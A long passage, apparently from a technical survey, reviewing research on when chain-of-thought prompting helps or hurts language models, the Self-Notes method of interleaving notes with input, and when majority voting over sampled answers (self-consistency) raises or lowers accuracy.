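In published comparisons, chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly on symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks. For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points for symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues did not count this difference as a success, because the longer outputs also used more computation.

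Published results may favour methods that worked, so the group also ran 14 models on 20 data sets and found the same pattern. Individual gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while tests of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension showed little or no change. The pattern was similar with few-shot and zero-shot prompts. On the 13 data sets outside mathematics and formal logic, only 59 of the 182 model–data set pairs showed a statistically significant gain. Nearly half of those were on MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice exam questions, or its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

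MMLU contains some mathematics, and Sprague and colleagues sorted its questions crudely, by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Those with an equals sign accounted for up to 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Because the test depends partly on what the model writes, it is more useful for explaining the gain than for deciding in advance when to ask for steps.

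To find out why the gain is so concentrated, they split problems into planning and execution. For Ana's pens, the plan is the expression 3 × 4 − 5, and execution is computing 12 and then 7. They had models write the plan as a short program or a set of logical formulas, then either answer immediately, work through the plan in steps, or pass it to an external program that computes the result. In many cases, a plan followed by an immediate answer captured only a small part of the gain. Working through the plan in steps did much better, and using the external program usually did best. Chain of thought therefore helps mostly with calculating and tracking results, which ordinary software does more reliably.

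This seems to conflict with LaMDA's results on GSM8K, where writing an equation did not help because the model could not translate the question into one. The difference is probably due to the models. Models from 2024 could often write a correct plan straight away, so written steps mainly helped them execute it.

Even on symbolic tasks, chain-of-thought prompting works less well when the problems are longer or more complex than the demonstrations. Given demonstrations with two words, PaLM joined the last letters of two words almost perfectly, but its accuracy was 63.0% with four. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar result for Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, where chain of thought helped only when the demonstrations closely matched the test problems. The gain shrank quickly as the problems became more complex than the demonstrations.

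### Tasks on which steps lower accuracy

Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six of these tasks for language models and found that chain-of-thought prompting consistently hurt performance on three.

Chain of thought lowered most models' accuracy on an artificial grammar task. The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules, and must classify a new string as following the rules or not. GPT-4o scored 87.5% with a direct answer and 64.4% with chain of thought, where guessing gives 50%. Most of the other models also got worse, though by less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o's direct answers scored 94.0%, but this difference is harder to interpret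 because it compares two different models.

The second task was to pick out a face seen earlier from five candidates that all fit the same verbal description, so describing the face in words was of little use. All six models that could process images scored lower with chain of thought, though one drop was too small to be significant. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

The third task was learning the labels of ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label correctly for eight of the ten, and the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average with direct answers and 12.5 with chain of thought. In many chain-of-thought runs, it had not learned all ten labels when the test stopped after 15 rounds, and its score stayed at about eight out of ten, which is what the imperfect feature alone would give. When Liu and colleagues explicitly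 told the model to match licence plates, chain of thought caught up with direct answering, so the harm came from the kind of reasoning the model used by default.

The other three tasks gave mixed results. On one set of questions about logical inconsistency, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. It made no significant difference to judging water levels in tilted cups. It mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features, which models can add up but people cannot easily remember. Liu and colleagues were looking for tasks where chain of thought fails, so these results do not indicate how common such tasks are.

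Turning on built-in reasoning has similarly uneven effects in recent models. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means. It hurt on some trick questions and everyday physics questions, where further reasoning sometimes led the model away from a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers on questions about what other people believe or intend. Harder questions could cause both, but limiting reasoning tokens improved performance, which suggests that the length itself caused some of the errors.

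*SyntaxBench* (2026) tests models on simple character operations, such as checking for palindromes. Given one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off. Gemma4-31B did equally well with thinking on and off on four tasks where its scores were nearly perfect. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 99.8% at finding the longest string, which the paper presents as a case where reasoning helps. However, that model always reasons before answering, so there is no score without reasoning for comparison.

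### Why the instruction adds little now

The instruction "Let's think step by step" worked in 2022 because models could write useful steps but usually did not. After a bare question, the most probable continuation was a short answer, and the instruction made a worked solution more probable. Developers have since trained models on many worked solutions, so they now tend to write the steps without being asked. Sprague and colleagues noted this of ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 in 2024, and *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports the same of DeepSeek V3, although it is not a reasoning model.

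The measured gain from a chain-of-thought instruction is accuracy with it minus accuracy without it. If a model writes much the same steps either way, the gain is close to zero, however much the steps help. A small gain therefore doesn't show that reasoning has stopped being useful. Claude Opus 4.5's thinking mode, for example, still improved its score on GPQA Diamond.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-thought prompting on GPQA Diamond in a Wharton business school report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They gave eight models each of the 198 questions 25 times under each of three conditions. One prompt told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking, one added "Think step by step", and one left the form of the reply open. The table shows the change in average accuracy from the direct prompt to the step-by-step prompt for the models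 with figures in the report's summary.

| Model | Type | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Instruction-tuned | +13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Instruction-tuned | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Instruction-tuned | +4.4 (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3 |

Even the larger gains overstate what a user would get by adding the instruction. The baseline prompt forbade the reasoning steps that many of these models write by default, so part of each gain is accuracy that the baseline lost to this restriction. When Meincke and colleagues let the instruction-tuned models reply without restriction, most of these models wrote a short chain of thought without being asked.

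Step-by-step prompting also made some models less consistent, which can't be seen from average accuracy or from a single run per question. Meincke and colleagues measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 attempts. With the step-by-step prompt, that share rose by 10.1 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell by 17.2 points (34 of the 198 questions) for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also fell for Gemini 2.0 Flash, despite that model's large average gain. Writing out steps helped with hard questions but occasionally led to errors on questions that the model otherwise always got right.

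The instruction also slowed responses. Instruction-tuned models took 35% to 600% longer than when they answered directly. Reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer, or 10 to 20 seconds more per question, and their scores rose or fell by about three points. These models had already reasoned before they began to reply, so the instruction mostly lengthened their output.

Explicit guidance can also reduce performance. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) compares chain-of-thought prompts to the hand-designed features of early machine learning, which helped weak systems but later limited stronger ones that could find better solutions themselves. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to models such as o3 and o4-mini, says that telling them to "think step by step" is unnecessary and can sometimes hinder performance. For the newer GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends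 describing the desired result and prescribing the steps only when the exact path matters.

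## Does it help to take notes while reading the problem?

With a scratchpad or a chain of thought, the model starts writing only after it has read the whole problem. People reading a long story draw conclusions along the way and do not reread it from the beginning for every question. Lanchantin and colleagues designed Self-Notes to let a language model do something similar by pausing to write notes as it reads.

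### How a note gets into the text

A language model predicts the next token at every position, even where the input already supplies it. Normally the program running the model ignores those predictions. Self-Notes uses them to decide when to pause:

1. The model reads the input one token at a time.
2. If its most probable next token is one of a small set of start tokens, it stops reading and writes a note.
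3. The note ends when the model writes an end token or reaches a fixed length.
4. The note stays in the context at that point, and the model goes on to the next token of the input.

Lanchantin and colleagues give the example of a story about Alice, a box and a key.

| Text in the context | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Alice has the box. Alice is at the park. | Input |
| *The box is at the park.* | A note that combines the two sentences |
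| The key is in the box. | Input |
| *The key is at the park.* | A note that combines the first note with the new sentence |
| Where is the key? | Question |

The model must combine three facts in one pass to answer directly, but only two to write each note. Notes can also track values that change. If a program sets x to 5 and then adds 1, the model can write x = 6 and refer to that later.

The tokens that start and end a note depend on the task. In stories, notes begin with "SQ:" and end with a full stop. In programs, they begin with "print" and end with a semicolon. In arithmetic problems, they are enclosed in parentheses.

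### Four ways to obtain notes

The simplest way to teach a model to take notes is supervised training on examples that already contain correct notes. The researchers can generate these automatically for artificial stories and programs, but not for most ordinary text.

In the semi-supervised version, only some training examples have notes. The others start with a special token, which the researchers leave out at test time so that the model writes notes. On Toy-Story, a set of artificial stories like the one about Alice, notes on 100 of the 10,000 training examples were enough to beat direct answering, and the benefit levelled off at about 2,500. On the task of tracking variables in programs, accuracy began to improve when about 5% of the examples had notes, and it kept improving as more did.

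The unsupervised version trains on stories with final questions and answers but no notes. Because training covers every token, the model learns to generate questions as well as answers, and can insert both partway through a story. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 stories and tested it on questions that combine four facts. It scored 57.9% when it answered directly and 61.8% when it could insert its own questions and answers. Making it five times as likely to start a question raised the score to 68.2%. Sampling several sets of notes and keeping the one that led to the most confident answer gave 79.1%, and further training on stories with the model's own notes gave 85.8%. The sampling step used more computation than the direct baseline.

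The fourth way is prompting, in which a few demonstrations with notes in them show a pretrained model what to do.

### How much of the gain came from the context window?

In the supervised experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, separately for each method. The table gives accuracy in percent. In every row except the first Algorithmic one, the test problems were longer or needed more steps than those in training.

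| Task | Test problems | Direct | Scratchpad | Self-Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy-Story | Four facts to combine | 37.4 | 94.2 | 97.8 |
| Algorithmic | 2–100 statements | 44.6 | 72.2 | 95.5 |
| Algorithmic | 101–200 statements | 24.4 | 11.6 | 85.0 |
| Boolean Variable | 9–19 statements | 71.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 |
| Chess Piecetype | More than 80 moves | 82.9 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Chess Move | More than 80 moves | 39.8 | 29.9 | 41.8 |

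The largest gap between Self-Notes and the scratchpad, 73 points on the longer Algorithmic programs, comes mostly from GPT-2's context limit rather than a difference in reasoning. The task is to find the final value of a variable in a program. The scratchpad had to copy the entire program and insert the intermediate values, whereas Self-Notes added only the values. GPT-2's context window holds 1,024 tokens, so a program that fills more than half of it leaves no room for a copy. The scratchpad model ran out of space on most of these programs before it could answer, which explains why it did worse than direct answering.

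Boolean Variable is a fairer comparison because it also involves tracking variables, but its programs are short enough for every method to fit. Self-Notes led the scratchpad by only 1.5 points there, less than the reported variation of more than 2 points in each score. On Toy-Story, where the full text also fitted, Self-Notes led by 3.6 points. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this lead to the distance between the facts and the reasoning, since a note comes right after the relevant sentence, while a scratchpad comes after the whole story.

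Needing less space was an advantage with GPT-2, but current models have context windows hundreds of times larger. The scratchpad layout also used more space than necessary. In Toy-Story the scratchpad listed only the inferred facts, and a similar list of changed values might have fit in the context window for many of the Algorithmic programs.

The scratchpad did poorly on Chess Move, and the window does not explain why. The task is to predict where a piece moves next in a real game, given its starting square. The scratchpad copies the game so far and adds the type of each piece that moved. The same layout worked well on Chess Piecetype, where the model only has to name the piece on a given square in the same games. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the model could not learn to copy the pieces and predict a move at the same time. Predicting a move takes more than knowing the pieces, and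 Self-Notes, which avoids the copying, beat direct answering by only 2 points.

### Extra labels, extra computation or useful content?

Training with notes gives a model more labelled data. In Toy-Story, 10,000 stories contain about 80,000 questions and answers with notes and 10,000 without. To check whether this explained the gain, Lanchantin and colleagues trained the direct-answering model on 16 times as many stories. Self-Notes still did far better, although the direct-answering model now had about twice as many questions and answers.

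The model also had to write the notes during the test. When the researchers trained it with notes but stopped it from writing any during the test, accuracy on the four-fact questions fell to 29.0%, below the 37.4% of a model trained without notes. The unfamiliar format probably explains part of this drop. When the researchers supplied correct notes during the test, accuracy was 99.8%, and it reached 100% even on the longer Algorithmic programs. Most of the remaining errors on those programs therefore came from wrong or missing notes.

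Another experiment replaced the notes with underscores, dummy tokens that give the model extra computation but no content. In Toy-Story, underscores worked better where notes would have gone than after every sentence or at the end, where a scratchpad would go. This suggests that extra computation can be more useful in the middle of a text, but an underscore placed exactly where two facts can be combined may also work as a hint. Notes helped much more than underscores in any position. On Chess Piecetype, underscores raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.8%, while notes raised it to 94.8%.

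### Prompting larger models to take notes

The prompted experiments used word problems and the Algorithmic task. As before, k is the number of demonstrations, and accuracy is in percent.

| Model | Test set | k | Direct | Chain of thought | Self-Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | MultiArith | 8 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 21.0 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | GSM8K | 5 | not run | 11.4 | 13.4 |
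| Llama 2, 70 billion | MultiArith | 8 | 33.3 | 94.5 | 96.2 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | GSM8K | 8 | 16.5 | 55.9 | 59.9 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Algorithmic, 2–100 statements | 5 | 23.3 | 37.4 | 40.3 |

Self-Notes scored highest in every row, but except with GPT-J, its lead over chain of thought was between 1.7 and 4 points. If the two scores in each row are treated as independent samples, the lead with Llama 2 on GSM8K is about twice its standard error, and the lead is less than twice its standard error in the other two Llama 2 rows and with GPT-3. The wording of the demonstrations could affect scores as much as the choice of method. Demonstrations by Wei and colleagues' three writers produced GSM8K scores that spanned 3.3 points with the same model and method, and Lanchantin and colleagues report each score for a single set of demonstrations. They also never compared different numbers of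 demonstrations with the same model and task, so these results provide no evidence of how many Self-Notes needs.

On the Algorithmic programs with 2 to 100 statements, taking notes while reading scored 23 points higher than written steps with GPT-2, but only 3 points higher with Llama 2. Llama 2's larger context window could explain the smaller gap, but so could its much larger size or the fact that it learned the format from a prompt.

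The GPT-3 result is hard to interpret because its baseline is so low. Wei and colleagues had reached 46.9% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting and a GPT-3 model of the same size. Lanchantin and colleagues describe their version as less powerful, but in the appendix they name text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released after the one Wei and colleagues used.

The prompts also mixed reasoning during reading with reasoning afterwards. In many demonstrations, the last note comes after the question and calculates the answer, like a short chain of thought. Self-Notes here spreads the reasoning steps through the problem but often leaves the last one for the end.

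### A test that separated notes from a final calculation

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StreamingThinker*, made that separation with Qwen3-4B, an open-weight reasoning model. They fine-tuned it to write a reasoning step after each sentence, skipping irrelevant ones. After reading everything, the model either answered at once, reasoned over the whole problem first, or reasoned over it and then checked its work. In their "interleaved" mode, the steps and the input form a single sequence, much as in Self-Notes. The table compares this mode with ordinary reasoning after the input, with and without fine-tuning on solutions from a larger model. GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K, and MetaMathQA test mathematics, the next two datasets test logic, and the last two contain questions about passages of text.

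| Data set | After input, original model | After input, fine-tuned | Notes only | Notes, then reasoning | Notes, reasoning and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 85.5 | 89.0 | 41.0 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| MetaMathQA | 77.4 | 83.3 | 65.5 | 75.4 | 78.3 |
| ProofWriter | 62.0 | 86.3 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| LogicNLI | 49.2 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 62.7 |
| HotpotQA | 57.5 | 60.8 | 53.7 | 57.6 | 59.8 |
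| PubMedQA | 60.9 | 67.5 | 57.1 | 63.3 | 64.6 |

On GSM-Symbolic, notes alone gave less than half the accuracy of ordinary reasoning, and adding a final round of reasoning recovered most of the difference. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the model's notes contain the total amount of popcorn and one brother's share, but the problem is to find how much more the other brother has. That takes two more subtractions, which the notes-only model has to do without writing them down.

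Whether note-taking appears to help depends on the baseline. The model that took notes with reasoning and a check outperformed the original model on five of the six sets, but on all six it did worse than the model fine-tuned on ordinary solutions. The second comparison is fairer because both models were fine-tuned. It is still not perfectly matched, because the training solutions came from different procedures and the ordinary ones were longer.

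Taking notes while reading mainly made answers faster. Tong and colleagues fed in the text at 150 words per minute, about the rate of speech. On GSM-Symbolic, the delay before an answer fell from 47.7 seconds for the original model to 15.5 seconds with notes, reasoning and a check. A version that could read and write at the same time cut the delay to 9.8 seconds and scored 85.6%. This saving depends on slow input, because a typed prompt arrives all at once and the model has no time to work while it waits for more text.

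Putting the question before the passage also helped. When the passage came first, the model could not identify which sentences mattered, and it wrote much more on the sets where most of the text was irrelevant.

### Notes matter more when the model cannot look back

There is a theoretical reason to expect only a small benefit for transformers. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies state-space models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state. In the task it analyses, the input is a starting number followed by a series of lookup tables with N entries each. The model has to look up the number in the first table, look up the result in the second, and so on.

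Zubić and colleagues proved that if a model with L layers reads all L + 3 tables before it starts reasoning, d²p must be at least proportional to N/L³, where d is the number of values in each layer's state and p is the number of bits per value. The state therefore has to grow with the tables, however long the model reasons afterwards. If the model instead writes one token after each input token, a single layer can solve the task with a state of only about log N bits, because it can record each result and discard the rest of the table. As with Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs, training might not find such a model.

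Zubić and colleagues think the timing of notes matters less for transformers, because a transformer can look back at any earlier token in its window. The GPT-2 results mostly fit this view. Notes led the scratchpad by 12 points on Chess Move but by less than 4 on the other tasks, excluding Algorithmic, where the window ran out.

Very long documents create the same problem for current models. The system in *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026) reads a document in chunks and, after each one, rewrites a set of running notes within a character limit. The model works from the question, its notes and the current chunk. It cannot go back for anything it left out of the notes, whereas Self-Notes keeps all of the original text and adds to it.

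### Notes can go out of date

In the Algorithmic task, a correct note-taker writes a new value whenever a variable changes. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested what happens when the situation changes after the last note. Their agents, based on two Qwen models, had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Between actions, the system announced that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether it was now locked. The full history stayed in the prompt, so the agents could always work out whether a file was locked.

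Most of the benefit came from reasoning immediately before each action. For Qwen3-8B, 22.8% of attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule when the agent acted without reasoning, and about 2% did when it reasoned first. Also keeping its earlier reasoning in the prompt lowered the rate by only 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped more in episodes twice as long, where the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.7%.

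Old notes helped agents that did not reason before acting, as long as the notes were still true. But after an unlocked file became locked, Qwen3-8B moved it in 31 of 75 cases with its old notes in the prompt and in 10 without them. Reasoning before acting lowered the count with old notes from 31 to 21. Mouseli and Moayedi also gave the agent an accurate table of all the locks, but this did not help as much as the agent's own reasoning.

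### Related methods in current use, and Self-Notes as a baseline

Reasoning between pieces of input is now common in agents, which must respond to results as they arrive. For example, a report on a family of open-weight models, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes training data that alternates reasoning with actions and their results. Speech models use the same idea to avoid a pause after the user stops talking. *SHANKS* (2025) reasons silently about one stretch of speech while the next arrives, and completed 56.9% of its calls to outside software before the user had finished. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) trains a model to start its chain of thought once it has heard enough of the question. *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) has the model write several updates that it can reuse later, all while the user is still speaking.

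Tong and colleagues thought that their interleaved mode suffered because ordinary training text does not contain notes. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), who include some of the Self-Notes researchers, had a 120-billion-parameter model insert thoughts into web and mathematics text. They trained Llama-3-8B on the result, then used reinforcement learning to reward thoughts that helped the model predict what came next. Average accuracy on five mathematics and science tests rose from 4.7% to 33.9%, compared with 10.0% after training on a similar amount of plain text. After a further round of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the averages were 38.4% with the inserted thoughts and 16.5% with plain text.

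These gains do not show that the position of the thoughts matters. The thoughts came from a much larger model, and Tan and colleagues did not test the same thoughts at the end of each text. Qwen3-8B, which was already stronger, gained much less. Its score rose from 38.8% to 42.5% on GPQA Diamond but fell from 90.7% to 89.1% on GSM8K, and its scores on the other three tests changed by less than a point.

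Self-Notes has not become a standard baseline. Cai and colleagues mention it in one sentence as an extension of scratchpads but leave it out of their table of representative methods, which includes scratchpads, chain of thought and self-consistency. Mouseli and Moayedi cite it only as related work, and neither Tong and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues compare their results with it. No one appears to have independently replicated the original experiments. Rerunning the Algorithmic task with a context window large enough for the scratchpad would show how much of the 73-point gap remains.

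## When does voting over several sampled answers help, and when does it do harm?

Self-consistency, Wang and colleagues' method, samples m chains of thought from one prompt and returns the most frequent final answer. An answer's share of the votes estimates the total probability of all the chains that lead to it. Greedy decoding follows only one chain. For Ana's pens, suppose the most likely chain has a probability of 20% and ends in 17, three others with 15% each end in 7, and the remaining chains scatter over many answers. The correct answer, 7, has a total probability of 45% and will usually win a vote, even though the most likely chain is wrong.

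### Votes move towards the model's most probable answer

Take a question with only two possible answers, and let p be the chance that one sample is right. For an odd number of samples, the chance that most of them are right is

Σ C(m, j) pʲ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than m/2,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of m. With five samples and p = 0.6, the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the vote is right 68.3% of the time. With p = 0.4 it is right 31.7% of the time. With 41 samples, the two figures become about 90% and 10%.

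A correct answer can win without a majority if the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose it has a 40% chance and six wrong answers have 10% each. A five-sample vote, with ties broken at random, then picks the correct answer about 60% of the time, because two matching votes are often enough. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a lower bound on the probability that such a vote is correct, 1 − Σ exp(−m(√p₁ − √pᵢ)²), where m is the number of samples, p₁ is the probability of the correct answer, and the sum runs over the wrong ones. With 40 samples, the bound in this example is 89%. If a single wrong answer had the remaining 60%, adding samples would make the vote less accurate.

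Given enough samples, voting helps on questions where the model's most probable answer is correct and does harm where that answer is wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof based on the law of large numbers. As samples accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote settles on the most probable answer. The closer the two leading answers are in probability, the more samples this takes. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites theoretical work in which the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many.

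A test set usually contains both questions that voting helps and questions that it harms. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the probability p that a single sample is correct is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.45 for the other half. Overall accuracy is 67.5% with one sample, 69.9% with five, 69.4% with seven and about 63% with 41, and it approaches 50% as more are added. It rises and then falls because accuracy on the easy questions soon nears 100%, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps dropping. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed a similar rise and fall when GPT-3.5 answered high-school physics questions from MMLU, and they attributed it to this mix of easy and hard questions.

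A model's single-sample accuracy does not determine how voting will change it. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs five cases that all start at 75% accuracy. As votes are added, accuracy stays constant in one case, falls in another, rises slowly in a third, and changes direction in the other two. Sampling a second answer to each question reveals much more about the effect of voting, according to *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026). If a model's two answers are nearly always both right or both wrong, voting changes accuracy little. A model with lower single-sample accuracy can overtake a better one after voting if its errors vary more.

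*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measured separately where voting helps and where it does harm. An open-weight model judged whether a piece of work met each criterion on a list, repeating each judgment up to nine times. On the four-fifths of the criteria that it usually judged correctly, a seven-vote majority was right 99.6% of the time. On the others, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. The zero is partly a result of the method, because the same nine calls determined which group each criterion belonged to.

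### The original results

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 outputs per question and averaged their results over ten runs. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first for greedy decoding and then for self-consistency.

| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | StrategyQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1 → 7.3 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 53.3 → 54.9 | 51.4 → 55.7 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1 → 27.7 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 57.9 → 63.1 |
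| Codex, first version | 14.6 → 23.4 | 18.9 → 25.6 | 56.7 → 61.7 | 46.6 → 54.9 |
| Codex, second version | 60.1 → 78.0 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 79.0 → 81.5 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5 → 74.4 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 79.0 → 80.7 |

Voting raised every score in the table. On GSM8K, the two best models gained about 18 points and UL2 only 3, probably because UL2's most frequent answer was usually wrong. LaMDA's accuracy stayed at 8.2% with voting when it had to join the last letters of four words after seeing demonstrations with two words.

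PaLM gained only 1.7 points from voting on CSQA, although its accuracy could have risen by 21. This may be because mistaken beliefs about everyday life recur from one chain to the next, while calculation errors vary. The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the small gain, since AQuA is also multiple-choice and PaLM gained 12.5 points there.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for the whole output. This probability is the product of the token probabilities, so longer outputs get much smaller weights. With these weights, PaLM scored 59.9% on GSM8K. Correcting for length by using the geometric mean, exp((1/n) Σ log pⱼ) for an output of n tokens with probabilities pⱼ, raised the score to 74.1%, almost the same as the plain vote's 74.4%. The corrected weights were so similar that they hardly changed the result, and Wang and colleagues concluded that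 the model could not distinguish well between its right and wrong solutions. Dividing each answer's total weight by its number of votes gave only 22.1%, because frequent answers then lose their advantage.

They suggested starting with 5 or 10 samples, which gave most of the gain in most cases. UL2's results show how much this can vary:

| Test set | Greedy | 1 sample | 5 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
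| AQuA | 23.6 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 25.3 | 26.9 |
| MultiArith | 10.7 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 15.0 |

Five samples gave most of the gain on AQuA, but on MultiArith about half of the gain came after the tenth sample. A single sample did worse than greedy decoding on both datasets, so the first few votes partly made up for accuracy lost by sampling.

### Poor prompts and other sources of variety

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency with flawed demonstrations by replacing the numbers in the chains of thought with random ones, which produced steps such as "7 + 6 = 5", and keeping the correct final answers. LaMDA's greedy accuracy on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, and voting raised it to 23.4%. That is better than greedy decoding with correct demonstrations, but 4.3 points below voting with correct ones.

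The choice of prompt still affected accuracy after voting. With three sets of demonstrations, PaLM scored 56.5%, 54.6% and 54.0% with greedy decoding, and 74.4%, 72.1% and 70.4% with voting. Voting added at least 16 points for each set, but the gap between the best and the worst widened from 2.5 to 4 points. Voting helped zero-shot chain of thought even more, raising accuracy from 43.0% to 69.2%. It helped little when prompts led LaMDA to write only equations, raising accuracy from 5.0% to 6.5%. Wang and colleagues thought that such short outputs left less room for different lines of reasoning.

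Varying the prompt was a poor substitute for sampling. A vote over PaLM's greedy answers scored 59.6% with 40 different orders of the demonstrations and 58.9% with 40 different sets of demonstrations. Voting across models was worse still. LaMDA, PaLM and the first Codex together scored 33.3%, well below PaLM alone, since two weak models can outvote a strong one.

On some language tasks, chain of thought lowered accuracy, and voting more than made up the loss. On one data set that tests whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answers, 81.0% with a greedy chain of thought and 88.4% with self-consistency. The comparison gives voting an advantage, because self-consistency used 40 sampled outputs and the direct method used one.

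### How most questions can get worse while accuracy rises

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how voting affects accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Two small instruction-tuned models each answered all 198 questions at least 64 times. Bahuguna used these answers to estimate, for each question, how often a single sample and a 64-sample vote would be right.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
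|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Overall accuracy with one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Overall accuracy with a 64-sample vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |

Overall accuracy rose because the gains, though fewer, were larger than the losses. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of being right on each of six questions, where a particular wrong answer is more likely, and a 70% chance on each of four others. A single sample per question scores 37% on average. Voting over many samples takes accuracy to about zero on the six and about 100% on the four, so the average rises to about 40% even though accuracy falls on most of the questions.

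The format of the test adds to this imbalance. Voting lowers accuracy in the long run only where a wrong option is more probable than the right one. The right option then has a probability below 50%, so the loss is less than 50 points. But with four options, the right one can lead with a probability just over 25%, so the gain can approach 75 points. The largest gains Bahuguna found were 66 and 70 points.

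The share of questions harmed overstates the damage. A question counts as harmed if voting lowers a model's accuracy on it from 5% to zero, even though a single answer would almost always have been wrong too. Llama also scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The overall gain is also uncertain. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna set aside to test predictions made in advance, Qwen scored 31.8% both with and without voting, so its whole gain came from the other 47 questions, which were easier.

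Voting can also do harm when there are too few votes. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared one greedy answer with a five-sample vote for two models of at most about a billion parameters. They ran each model at normal precision and in a compressed 4-bit version, on 200 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, with a compressed Qwen model on MATH-500, it corrected 4% of the answers but made 7% wrong that had been right, so accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%. This net loss of six questions came from a single run and could easily be chance.

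When a vote replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes in 80% to 90% of cases. These models typically gave three or four different answers in five attempts. More samples make a wrong result more certain on Bahuguna's questions, but here they might sometimes reverse it, if the correct answer is the most probable one and lost the vote by chance. Yang and colleagues used only five samples, so they could not tell whether more would reverse a wrong result or make it more certain.

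### Small gains near the ceiling

Voting can add little when a model is already right almost every time. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Flash-Lite, the smaller one, gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA with 20 samples. Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Token use grew almost in proportion to the number of samples, and Loo argued that the method is now wasteful on problems that models already solve reliably.

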